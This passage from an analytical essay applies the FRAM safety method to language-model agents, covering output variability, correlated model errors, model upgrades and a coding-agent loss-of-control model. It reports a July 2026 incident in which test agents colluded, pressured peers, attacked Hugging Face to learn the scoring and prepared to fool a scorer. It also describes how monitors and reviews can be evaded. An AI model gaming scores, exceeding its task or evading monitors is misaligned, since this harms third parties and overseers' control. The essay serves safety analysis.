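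This variation differs from the variation between repeated runs. A company may see a 37-point difference after an engineer changes a setting, or when it compares its results with another company's, but it won't see one from Monday to Tuesday if it uses the same harness every day. Such changes would be rare but have a large effect, which is how Hollnagel describes organisational functions, and an organisation often chooses the settings.

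The result can also support the technological default. A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for variation, so the model must have been very steady at these games in that harness. A defender of the default could say that the adapter, unlike the Standard harness, supplies the model's nominal conditions. That seems fair for a model whose developer has said how to run it. But the developer's preferred settings don't make the model steady at every task, and few tasks are as well defined as a game with a score.

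### Frequency, amplitude and source

The main sources of variation fit into FRAM's vocabulary without much difficulty:

| Source | Place in FRAM | Frequency | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Endogenous | Can change with every run | Often only the wording, but large if it changes an action |
| Load on the server | Exogenous | Can change with every request | Tiny at first, but can grow in the same way |
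| Harness and settings | Exogenous, if the analyst treats the harness as a condition of the model's work | Changes when someone alters them | Can be very large |
| Wording of the request | Upstream | Changes with whoever writes it | Depends on the model and the task |
| Websites and databases the agent reads | Upstream | Changes whenever their contents do | Depends on the task |

The harness is the least certain entry. If the analyst treats the model and harness together as the agent, a changed setting is a change inside the agent, so the source is endogenous. The analyst could instead treat the harness as a working condition. Either choice works as long as the analyst makes it before comparing results. Otherwise, the same 37 points could be attributed to the agent in one analysis and to its working conditions in another.

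An agent's output varies with high frequency and sometimes large amplitude, which is closest to Hollnagel's default for human functions. This similarity doesn't show whether the agent also adjusts to its circumstances as people do. People's variability often has causes that an analyst can look for, such as a long shift or an absent colleague. Variability from an agent's random choices has no such warning signs, and the agent doesn't tire from one run to the next.

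It is also hard to say whether an agent varies as much as a person. None of these studies had people repeat the same tasks under the same conditions, and Hollnagel gives no number for the "large" amplitude of human functions. The evidence is better suited to comparing agents with the default for technological functions than with people.

### Model calls that are steady enough

The default still suits some uses of language models. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming letters into four piles: appointments, prescriptions, test results and everything else. The program around the model accepts only those labels and otherwise prompts the model again. The model runs at temperature zero on the hospital's own server, with calculations that don't depend on batch size. The same letter will then always go into the same pile.

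Several findings point this way. He's team got 1,000 identical answers after their fix, and agents were generally more consistent on the structured customer service tasks than on open-ended questions. Princeton's *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on one of the two sets of tasks and 0.61 on the other. Sorting letters is even more constrained, because the model makes a single choice and there are no later steps where a mistake could grow.

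However, a program that accepts only four labels can't check whether the model chose the right one. Asking again after an invalid answer makes the Output more precise but sometimes later, so part of the variability moves from Hollnagel's precision scale to his timing scale. The guarantee of the same answer also covers only identical letters, which a hospital rarely receives. Two patients may ask for the same prescription in slightly different words, and a deterministic model could still put one letter in the wrong pile. To find out whether the sorting is consistent in the way that matters to staff, the hospital would have to test it with many letters that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

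Even so, it is sensible to start by treating this function as technological. If the model always sends letters from physiotherapists to the wrong pile, the error is predictable, so the clerk who receives them can learn to expect it, or someone can correct the program.

The claim that machines give steady output under nominal conditions is nearly always a bad starting point for an agent that chooses its own steps through a long task. Such agents have given mixed results across many models and kinds of task, even when nothing was deliberately changed. Their output is steady on many tasks, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

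An analyst can find out how much an agent's output varies by repeating the actual task, though this takes more runs than people might expect. An agent that fails one time in ten has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing five trial runs without a failure, and a 12% chance of completing 20.

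## Whether an agent behaves like a person or an organisation

A language-model agent's results can change a lot from one run to the next, which is how Hollnagel expects human functions to vary. But an analyst who labels the agent's work human will also look for the causes of variation that Hollnagel lists for people. If agents vary for other reasons, the analyst will be right about the size of the variation but look for the wrong causes. Labelling the work organisational carries the same risk, because that label has its own list of causes.

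### Fatigue, workload and bias

Hollnagel's physical causes mostly have no counterpart in language-model agents. Agents don't fall ill or get hungry, and the time of day affects them only if the server is busier at certain hours.

Fatigue is the human trait that comes closest to fitting an agent. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, a review of research on working with these systems, report that language models systematically lose information from the middle of long inputs. An agent that has worked for hours may have to find one instruction among hundreds of pages of its own notes and search results, so its work may get worse as the job goes on, as a tired person's does. But the cause is the amount of text, not the hours. An agent that has just read a very long file has the same problem, and starting again from a short summary removes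 it. An analyst who would ask a nurse when the shift began should therefore ask how much the agent has had to read.

Hollnagel counts workload as a form of stress, and here agents have a clearer counterpart. Buteau, in *Why AI Coding Agents Fail When Software Gets Real*, describes an experiment in which agents built the same blogging service under four levels of requirements. The researchers paired two sets of agent software with several models, including GPT-5.2. Engineer's Codex's *AI Analysis*, which seems to summarise the same experiment, gives the average cost of each requirement, based on pairs of tasks that differed in that requirement alone:

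| Added requirement | Fall in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Use the PostgreSQL database | 19.3 |
| Use the SQLite database | 14.3 |
| Divide the code into prescribed layers | 9.1 |
| Use a standard library for talking to the database | 1.0 |

Buteau thinks the extra rules interfere with the agent's ability to solve the main problem. Another explanation that fits the figures is that a database gives an agent more things to get wrong, such as the connection and the queries. People would find the job harder too. The experiment therefore shows that agents do worse when they have more to do, but it doesn't show that they have anything like stress. Both accounts are blog posts, so the figures are second-hand.

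Biased judgement, one of the psychological causes, has a good counterpart in language models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chances of 568 events from a forecasting website. All three overestimated the chances, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters had leaned the same way on much the same topics (a correlation of 0.87), and Spiro suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. The correlation is based on only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

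Personality and cognitive style help explain why two people do the same job differently, but not why two copies of one model do, because the copies start out identical. Differences like those between people are more likely between a model and its replacement.

### Pressure from other agents

Hollnagel treats peer pressure and other people's expectations as part of a person's working conditions. The best evidence that agents respond to something similar comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had exercises that were impossible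 to complete as instructed, and together they looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little computing budget left and asking them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' scores. One recruiter argued that the other agent had already lost its chance of a score, that the experiment would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Wijk and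 colleagues found that agents did so even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

A nurse who gives in to colleagues may be thinking about working with them again next week. The agents may simply have treated one another's requests as instructions, since one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Perrier and Bennett's position paper suggests why a model could confuse the two. A language model receives everything as text, so a rule from its operator and a request from a stranger arrive in the same form. In FRAM, an analyst can record the other agents' messages as upstream Outputs that act as Control, without deciding whether "pressure" is the right word.

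An ordinary user could have a similar effect by insisting that a correct answer is wrong. Before relying on an agent, a hospital could test for this by having staff dispute answers they know are correct and counting how often the agent changes its answer.

The agents also prepared for a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never ran. After reading the paper describing the exercises, they concluded that a scorer would check how they had reached each answer. They had worked out early on how to produce the answers, and without such a check, submitting them would have earned full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected. People sometimes prepare in much the same way for an inspection that never takes place.

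### Speed and reputation

A large group of agents can change direction almost as quickly as a person. Six hours after the first post on the agents' main message board, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. Two days later, after one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds left their other projects to exploit it. By that afternoon, about 60% of messages concerned the attack. Supervisors who check on a human team once a day will usually catch a change of plan before it goes very far, but this whole episode could have happened between two daily checks.

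People also have reputations, which limit how far they will depart from normal practice. A pharmacist who cuts a corner may have to explain it to colleagues and could lose their licence. An agent without saved notes won't recall a commitment it made in an earlier job. Perrier and Bennett contrast such agents with people, who have a body and a continuous mind, and with companies, which the law treats as lasting entities.

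The incident partly supports this, since recruiters looked for agents that had little left to lose. But agents also gave themselves names, promised credit to one another and handed over unfinished work, so they had something like a reputation for as long as the shared messages lasted. An operator who wants agents to have a lasting record would have to keep one for them and make sure new copies read it.

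Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, go further and argue that a language model does not generate its own norms or goals. The agents in the incident did develop rules for sharing equipment, such as a call to stop or a veto, but Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that those rules served a goal that came from the test. Either way, a person brings some unwritten restraints to the job, and a FRAM analyst shouldn't assume that an agent does.

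### Errors that copies share

A second person's check is most likely to absorb the first person's variability if the two make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss one error in ten, and miss them independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker won't catch any that the first missed.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from shared error in models' back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. When the same model answered a question repeatedly, its answers scattered randomly around their average, with almost no correlation between the deviations (−0.010 to 0.032). But the average itself was wrong, so averaging repeated answers removes the scatter and leaves the shared error.

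Using a different model helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two collections of multiple-choice answers and asked how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
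| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The best models from two suppliers may therefore be less independent than they seem.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In the study of numerical estimates, averaging 15 models would have reduced their shared bias almost fourfold if their errors had been independent, but on one set of questions it didn't reduce the bias at all.

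It is harder to say whether models share errors more than people do. Kim and colleagues compare models with random guessing and did not test people, who also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of his three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Spiro probably overstates the gap between models and people. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Any two forecasts of the same event therefore share part of their error, even if they were made independently. If two people each tossed a coin to choose between answering 0% and 100%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.5. His human figure comes from another study, and he doesn't show that it was calculated the same way. All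 three models are also old. There is good evidence that different models often fail together, but weaker evidence on how they compare with a human team.

FRAM can easily hide this problem. Suppose one agent writes a payment instruction, a second reviews it and a third approves it, all using the same model. The FRAM diagram shows three functions, each with its own variability, and the review appears able to dampen the first agent's mistakes. The analyst could show the common source by adding a function that supplies the model, with its Output as a Resource for all three. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies FRAM to coding agents at an AI company, warns that routine variability can gradually erode the independence of safeguards. Safeguards that use the same model as the work they check may lack much of that independence from the start.

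### Changing the method when the task is blocked

Variation from run to run counts as adjustment only if it responds to a change in conditions. To test this, a researcher could run an agent 50 times on a task and 50 times on the same task with a file missing. If the agent asks for help in one run of the first set and 30 of the second, the missing file almost certainly caused the increase.

The blogging-service experiment had roughly the right design, since it changed one requirement at a time and kept the rest of the task the same. But the figures cover only the results, so an agent that tried three new approaches and failed would look the same as one that carried on as before.

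The July incident offers more direct evidence on method, though nobody designed it as an experiment. The exercises asked agents to break into a program by using a particular flaw, and their creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40% of the programs. The agents that looked for another way to pass usually had impossible exercises. The agent that started the main message board had worked out that its flaw could never reveal the answer, and then posted a request for ideas. Later, when Hugging Face rejected some connections as coming from bots, agents looked for other ways to connect. In both cases agents changed their method after meeting an obstacle, and in the first the agent identified the obstacle through its own reasoning.

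This is good evidence that agents can adjust, but it doesn't show how often they do. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The others may have given up, submitted a wrong answer or kept trying the original method. The study also had no matched group of agents given solvable versions of the same exercises.

The adjustments were approximate in Hollnagel's sense, because the agents acted on incomplete information and were wrong about the scoring. They fit less well with his assumption that people adjust to achieve an acceptable outcome. The agents adjusted towards a passing score, which wasn't the outcome OpenAI wanted. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) makes a related argument about programming, that agents deliver what people check instead of what they requested. People also work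 to targets at the expense of the job, so this doesn't separate agents from people completely. But the agents' adjustments do count against the assumption that machines never find a response that nobody specified.

### Many agents as an organisation

Hollnagel's organisational type covers groups of people whose activities are "explicitly organised in some way", so taken literally it excludes agents. A more useful test is whether a large group of agents is organised and whether it changes as organisations do.

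The July group had a good deal of organisation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that received them passed parts of the work to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. An agent that had little budget left gave its notes to a newer one with the same exercise, which is a simple form of organisational memory. According to Mother Jones, David Rein, a METR staff member who didn't take part in the investigation, said that the agents had developed a "dialect" and a "hierarchy".

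However, the agents had no official structure. Nobody at OpenAI had appointed the coordinators, and agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that the agents formed teams without prompting, but also that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. The company had therefore prepared them to cooperate, even though it hadn't planned this instance.

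The evidence may also make the group look more orderly than it was. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, too many for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

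The group was probably explicitly organised in Hollnagel's sense, since agents wrote out assignments and rules and others acted on them. However, his definitions mention informal groups only under the human type, and there he means small ones. A group of hundreds with no official standing therefore does not clearly fit either the human or the organisational type, whether its members are people or agents.

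The group's pattern of variation fits the organisational type poorly. Organisations change slowly, partly because managers have to agree on a change and staff have to learn it. These agents changed their main project within hours, and their organisation lasted only days. On 12 July many of the runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Short messages that would have puzzled an outsider often seemed clear to other agents, perhaps because about 95% of the agents ran on the same model and had similar exercises. Communication, which Hollnagel lists as a source of organisational variability, may therefore have been unusually easy.

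An ordinary company using agents is a different case. Suppose an insurer has 200 agents handling claims under one written policy, which managers revise twice a year. When a revision changes the rules on flood damage, all 200 agents start applying the new rules that day. The supplier may also replace the model, which changes behaviour in a similar way. Saßmannshausen and Wagener describe training as occasional, so that a model's behaviour stays fixed until its developer retrains or replaces it. A new policy or model therefore fits the organisational pattern, as a changed harness does.

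Between revisions, each agent still handles similar claims differently from one run to the next. FRAM can represent deciding the policy and handling a claim as separate functions. Deciding the policy is an organisational function, which people perform, and its Output is a Control on handling a claim. The analyst can then examine the handling on its own, without having to call it organisational just because deciding the policy is.

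Compared characteristic by characteristic, agents match each type only in part:

| | Human function | Organisational function | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High | Low | High, since each run can differ | Low for changes of policy or model, high when agents react to one another |
| Amplitude | Large | Large | Small on many tasks, large on some | Large when all the copies change together |
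| Internal sources | Fatigue, stress, illness, personality, bias | Communication, authority, culture, memory | Random choices, long inputs, bias | Messages, assignments, shared records |
| External sources | Peer pressure, norms, requirements | Customers, regulators, resources | Added requirements, server load | The operator's policy, computing budget |
| Similarity of errors | People often make different mistakes | Hollnagel gives no default | Copies share mistakes, and different models often do | One mistake can appear throughout the group |
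| Adjustment | Continual and approximate | Approximate and usually slow | Can change method at an obstacle, but nobody has measured how often | Can change direction within hours |
| Reputation | Lasts beyond the job | Lasts beyond the job | Ends with the job unless someone keeps a record | Lasts as long as the shared record |

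## What the type label changes in the analysis of a coding agent

An analyst who models an agent's work can accept a default that fits badly or override it. Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś faced that choice in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which applies FRAM and two other safety methods to an AI company whose engineers write software with a coding agent. The paper examines how such a company could lose control of its own code and infrastructure, so that people could no longer limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. It uses FRAM to see whether everyday variability could cause this even if every safeguard worked as designed.

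### Six functions

Their model has four foreground functions and two background ones:

| Function | Place | Who or what performs it | Main Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Foreground | A developer | Task description, approvals of single actions, a request to merge the finished change |
| To generate and execute code changes | Foreground | The agent and the software that runs it | Code with an explanation of it, logs of the session |
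| To integrate changes into the codebase | Foreground | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Code in use |
| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Foreground | Monitoring software and a human analyst | A risk score |
| To provide development infrastructure and compute | Background | Platform engineers | Computing, file and network access, logging tools |
| To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints | Background | Safety and security staff, and managers | The agent's standing instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds |

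A developer describes a task, the agent writes code and explains it, and the developer submits both for review. If the reviewers accept the change, it joins the codebase, the company's shared store of code, which the agent reads when it starts its next task. The monitoring software also reads each session's logs and gives the reviewers a risk score.

Most of the variability combines at the integration step, where reviewers have to use the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the risk score to decide whether to accept the code. The score may come too late to help, because the monitoring software examines a session only after it ends. Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of 30 minutes at OpenAI, so a reviewer there who accepted a change after ten minutes would not have the score.

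The policies affect all four foreground functions at once. Carlucci and colleagues treat the function that sets the policies as a background function because policies hardly change during one coding task. When they consider what happens over months, they move it to the foreground, as Hollnagel advises when an analyst doubts that a background function is constant.

No single type fits the integration function, because automated tests, an AI reviewer and a person share it. Carlucci and colleagues discuss these parts separately in their notes on variability. To label each part separately, an analyst would have to split the function into three.

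### Overriding the default

By default, FRAM would treat the agent's Output as steady. Carlucci and colleagues overrode this default because they think an agent's Output, like a person's, varies often, widely and with the context, but at the speed and scale of a machine. They add that an agent lacks the social accountability and awareness of the situation that restrain people.

They describe the agent's Output as ranging from correct, well-structured code to code with a security flaw that looks like a reasonable design choice. The explanation that comes with the code can also be misleading, though not necessarily deceptive, because the agent may sincerely but wrongly judge that a security check is redundant. They attribute the variability partly to the agent itself (limited ability, random sampling, training goals that conflict with security, and helpfulness that overrides caution) and partly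 to its instructions, its permissions and the code it reads.

The speed matters because an error rate that is tolerable in a person may not be tolerable in an agent. Suppose one change in 200 is harmful. A developer who finishes five changes a day produces a harmful one about every 40 working days, while a group of agents that finishes 1,000 a day produces five harmful ones a day. Carlucci and colleagues also think fast output makes developers and reviewers less careful, because the work looks easy. Hollnagel's timing scale includes Outputs that come too early, though few analysts would think to use it for code that arrives sooner than expected.

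Carlucci and colleagues argue for the override without measuring anything. Repeated runs of the same tasks support their claim about variability, at least for long tasks. There is less evidence about accountability, and it isn't clear how much of a developer's care comes from having to face colleagues rather than from skill or habit.

They also didn't apply the override to the AI reviewer, which they group with the automated tests and security scanners. They call the precision of this group relatively stable up to a fixed ceiling. That may be fair for the tests, but the AI reviewer is a language model like the agent. Its job is easier, because it makes one judgement about a finished change. Even so, in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers based on the same model shared only 52.2% of the defects they found between them, although some of that gap may come from what each reviewer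 had already seen. An analyst who doubts that the agent is steady should probably doubt the AI reviewer too.

### Patterns of resonance

Carlucci and colleagues then asked what would happen if several functions were acceptable rather than precise at the same time. They found four patterns that could weaken control of the agent without any safeguard failing. One of them, replacing the model, has enough evidence to need separate discussion.

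They call another "correlated control drift". Over months, staff make decisions that are each reasonable. They grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules alone while the number of changes to review grows. These decisions all come from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, weariness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent. The safeguards therefore weaken together, and a fault that one of them used to catch can pass through them all.

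"Codebase saturation" comes from the loop in the model. Each time reviewers accept the agent's work, more of the code, tests and documentation reflects the agent's judgement. People and programs then compare new changes with that material. If the agent consistently leaves out a certain safety check, its tests won't cover that check either, and after a year the omission will seem normal.

In "rationale-anchored review", the human reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and then confirms that the code does what the explanation says instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They offer no data on how strong the effect is, but a company could measure it fairly cheaply by withholding the explanation from half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted faults each half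 finds.

Carlucci and colleagues also report dropping two ideas that the method produced. In one, the agent leaked data through side effects of its work, which they found unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management. The rejected ideas are useful to know about because a reader might otherwise suspect that the researchers would accept any story about coupled functions.

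The patterns depend only partly on the override. Drift happens in the work of people and organisations, which FRAM already treats as variable. Codebase saturation requires an agent that repeats the same mistake, because varied mistakes would not leave a lasting slant in the code. The override matters mainly because it allows for unsound changes that the safeguards need to catch. If the agent's changes were always sound, a company could let its reviews become careless for years without harm, and an analyst who accepted the default would have little reason to worry about these patterns.

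### When the model is replaced

Carlucci and colleagues call the remaining pattern "model swap discontinuity". When a company upgrades the model inside its agent, the way the agent's work varies changes overnight. The monitoring thresholds and review rules still suit the old model, so they stop matching the agent's work at once, without the gradual signs that drift might give. The researchers think this could happen if staff get a new model before the company has finished testing it or before anyone has updated the monitors.

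The pattern can occur even if the agent doesn't vary from run to run, just as replacing a steady pump with a stronger steady pump can overwhelm the pipes. An engineer can compare the pump's rated pressure with the pipes, but a new model usually comes with benchmark scores, which measure how many tasks it solves and give little information about how it works.

Coding agents with similar success rates can work quite differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 60 pairs of agents. The agents in each pair ran in the same harness with different models, and their success rates were within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the number of actions and how often they ran tests. As a control, the researchers split repeated runs of a single agent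 into halves, which differed on two or more measures only 6.4% of the time. Most of the differences between paired agents therefore came from the model, not chance.

Not all of these pairs were an old model and its successor, but Badertdinov and Golubev also followed two families of models through 110 shared tasks:

| Model | Average actions per task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 |
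| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 |

An operator who had watched the Opus models take fewer actions over three versions would have wrongly expected the fourth to continue the trend. Changing a setting can also make an agent's past behaviour a poor guide. GPT-5.5 went from 24.2 actions to 43.4 when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting they tried.

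FRAM analysts normally ignore differences in how a function does its work if the Output is the same. In this model, though, the agent's session logs are an Output, and the monitoring function uses them. A monitor that raises an alarm when a session runs to twice the usual length would do so at about 49 actions if it were set for GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.6 Sol then replaced GPT-5.4, it could run to about 38 actions, three times its own average, without setting off the alarm. The code might be just as good as before, but the monitor would be less sensitive, though nobody had changed its settings.

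An operator also can't count on written rules to keep an agent's behaviour the same when the model changes. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same role description, memories of past decisions and rules, and tested them on scenarios from 12 regulated fields. They asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a decision to make and challenged its answer.

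| Model | Followed the rules after the challenge | Broke them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 93.8% | 6.2% |

A company that replaced Gemma with GLM would see compliance fall by only 3.3 percentage points, but the agent would break the rules about twice as often. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek made no detectable difference. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely statistically significant and could be chance, because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for their number.

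Asking the agent wouldn't have revealed any of this, because all three models' answers promised strong or absolute compliance in every run. The role description and memories, which are a Control in FRAM's terms, raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. These models came from different developers and were answering multiple-choice questions. An upgrade within one family may change behaviour less, but judging by the figures for actions per task, it can still change it a good deal.

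The effect of a new model also depends on the harness. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same change of model improved one coding agent more than twice as much as either of two others. Harnesses also change over time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness on 50 programming tasks with the same model, and the quality of the results still shifted.

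The same change in a model's Output can be trivial for a person and serious for a program, so whether the Output is still precise depends on which of them receives it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of several Claude models in which one version wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and another wrapped its answer in an extra layer of data. A developer would notice either within seconds, but a program waiting for the answer might stop. One function in the same test passed every check on one day and failed one the next, without a change of version. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the service, but ordinary variation between runs would explain it equally well.

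A company could look for such changes by giving the old and new versions the same set of requests. *RADE* (2026) has a simple measure for this:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* chooses for it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different kind of outcome. A high *D* isn't necessarily bad, since the new choices may be better. *D* doesn't count requests where the answer got worse but the kind of outcome stayed the same.

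With agents, *D* also needs a baseline. If an agent answers a request 80% of the time and refuses it 20% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A company that measured a *D* of 32% after an upgrade might blame the new model for variation the old one already had. It should first compare the old version with itself, as Badertdinov and Golubev did with their halves.

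According to *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor that keeps its old baseline after an upgrade may produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. The paper proposes suspending the agent until it passes new tests and the monitor has a new baseline. That is expensive for a company that relies on the agent daily, and it works only if the company knows its supplier has changed the model.

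OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case much like the pattern. A new internal model behaved differently from its predecessors in ways the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards before restoring it.

None of the six functions in Carlucci and colleagues' diagram supplies a new language model. They simplified the diagram on purpose and left out conditions that always hold in normal operation. An analyst could add choosing the language model as an organisational function, as with the insurer's policy on claims, and label the agent's work between upgrades separately.

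### Public documents and honest effort

FRAM is meant for work as people actually do it, which an analyst learns about by watching and interviewing them. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, such as safety policies and risk reports, and modelled a generic company from them. They acknowledge that this describes work as somebody imagined it. The patterns in their model follow from how the functions depend on one another, but can't be used to determine whether the safeguards at any particular company are drifting. That would require the company's own figures, such as the number and age of the permission exceptions it has granted, or the number of agent-written changes compared with what its reviewers can handle. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators consider requiring figures like these at intervals.

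They also expect other analysts would build different models from the same sources. A language model helped them identify couplings and suggest patterns, and they warn that this may have skewed which patterns they considered. They checked its suggestions, but it is easier to reject a bad suggestion than to notice a pattern the model left out.

FRAM itself has a deeper limit, because it assumes that variability arises from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent deliberately adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. All four of their patterns can occur without such an agent. But the possibility isn't remote, since the agents in the July 2026 incident spent days trying to fool a scorer they expected to face.

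The difference affects what an analyst can conclude from a reviewer's record. A reviewer who misses a fifth of ordinary faults will probably go on missing about a fifth of them. But if an agent works out which faults the reviewer misses and introduces only those, the analyst can learn almost nothing from the record about what will get through.

### A calculation with invented rates

Carlucci and colleagues did not quantify their patterns, and FRAM, a mainly qualitative method, has no agreed scale for doing so. According to *Strengths & Weaknesses* on the FRAM website, any numbers would have to describe how likely functions are to vary, not how likely they are to fail. Researchers have tried several schemes. For example, Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino used repeated random simulation to find critical functions and couplings in air traffic management (*A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional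 Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, 2016).

An example with invented rates can show what the type label does. A company's agent writes 1,000 changes, of which 10% are imprecise, meaning that they contain a fault someone should catch. An AI reviewer approves 20% of the faulty changes, and a human reviewer then approves 30% of the ones the AI approved.

| What the analyst assumes | Faulty changes written | Passed by the AI reviewer | Passed by the human reviewer |
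|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is technological, so its changes are precise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent varies, and the AI reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the agent's mistakes | 1,000 × 10% = 100 | 100 × 20% = 20 | 20 × 30% = 6 |
| The AI reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and always passes half of the faulty changes | 100 | 50 + (50 × 20%) = 60 | 60 × 30% = 18 |
| The same, and the agent's explanation persuades the human reviewer to pass 60% | 100 | 60 | 60 × 60% = 36 |

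If the analyst keeps the default technological label, the agent's output does not vary in the model, so the reviewers have no mistakes to miss. The analyst may record that the human reviewer is sometimes careless, but this does no harm in the model. If the analyst labels the agent's work human, its mistakes enter the model and 6 faulty changes per 1,000 get through, which shows much better where to look for problems. But Hollnagel's human type does not cover mistakes that a worker and the person checking the work are both likely to make, so an analyst who relied on it could stop at 6 when the true figure was 18.

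The shared blind spots are easy to miss because the AI reviewer's 20% may come from tests on faults made by the company's human programmers. The figure would be accurate for those faults, but the reviewer passes 60% of the agent's own faults, and the company would learn this only by testing the reviewer on them. With that result, the analyst could put 60% into the calculation and reach 18 without any theory about blind spots.

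Even with those blind spots, the AI reviewer is worth having, because without it the human reviewer would let through 30 faulty changes instead of 18. But the analyst would be wrong to treat it as a nearly independent check and, for example, cut the time people spend on reviews because the expected number of faults would then be so low.

The same rates show how a better model can leave the company's code no better. If a new model makes half as many faulty changes, 50 per 1,000, but explains them so well that the human reviewer approves 60% of those it sees instead of 30%, then 50 × 60% × 60% = 18 get through, as before. A company that tested only the model would see its faults halve but miss the change in the reviewer's approval rate. An analyst who had labelled the agent's work organisational would at least be watching for a jump when the model changed, but might not expect results to vary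 between runs of the same model.

The type label can directly affect the calculations. According to *FRAM Methodology Developments*, some groups assign each function a typical variability based on whether it is human, technological or organisational, and calculate the consequences automatically. In such a scheme, an analyst who picks "technological" from a menu may produce the row of zeros without deciding that the agent makes no mistakes. Slater and Hill's *Quantifying human factors in complex sociotechnical systems using the FRAM* proposes a different scheme that gives human functions an ability to adapt to variability, which technological functions normally lack unless someone designs it in. An agent labelled technological could then be modelled as steadier in its output and more rigid in handling a vague request than it really is.

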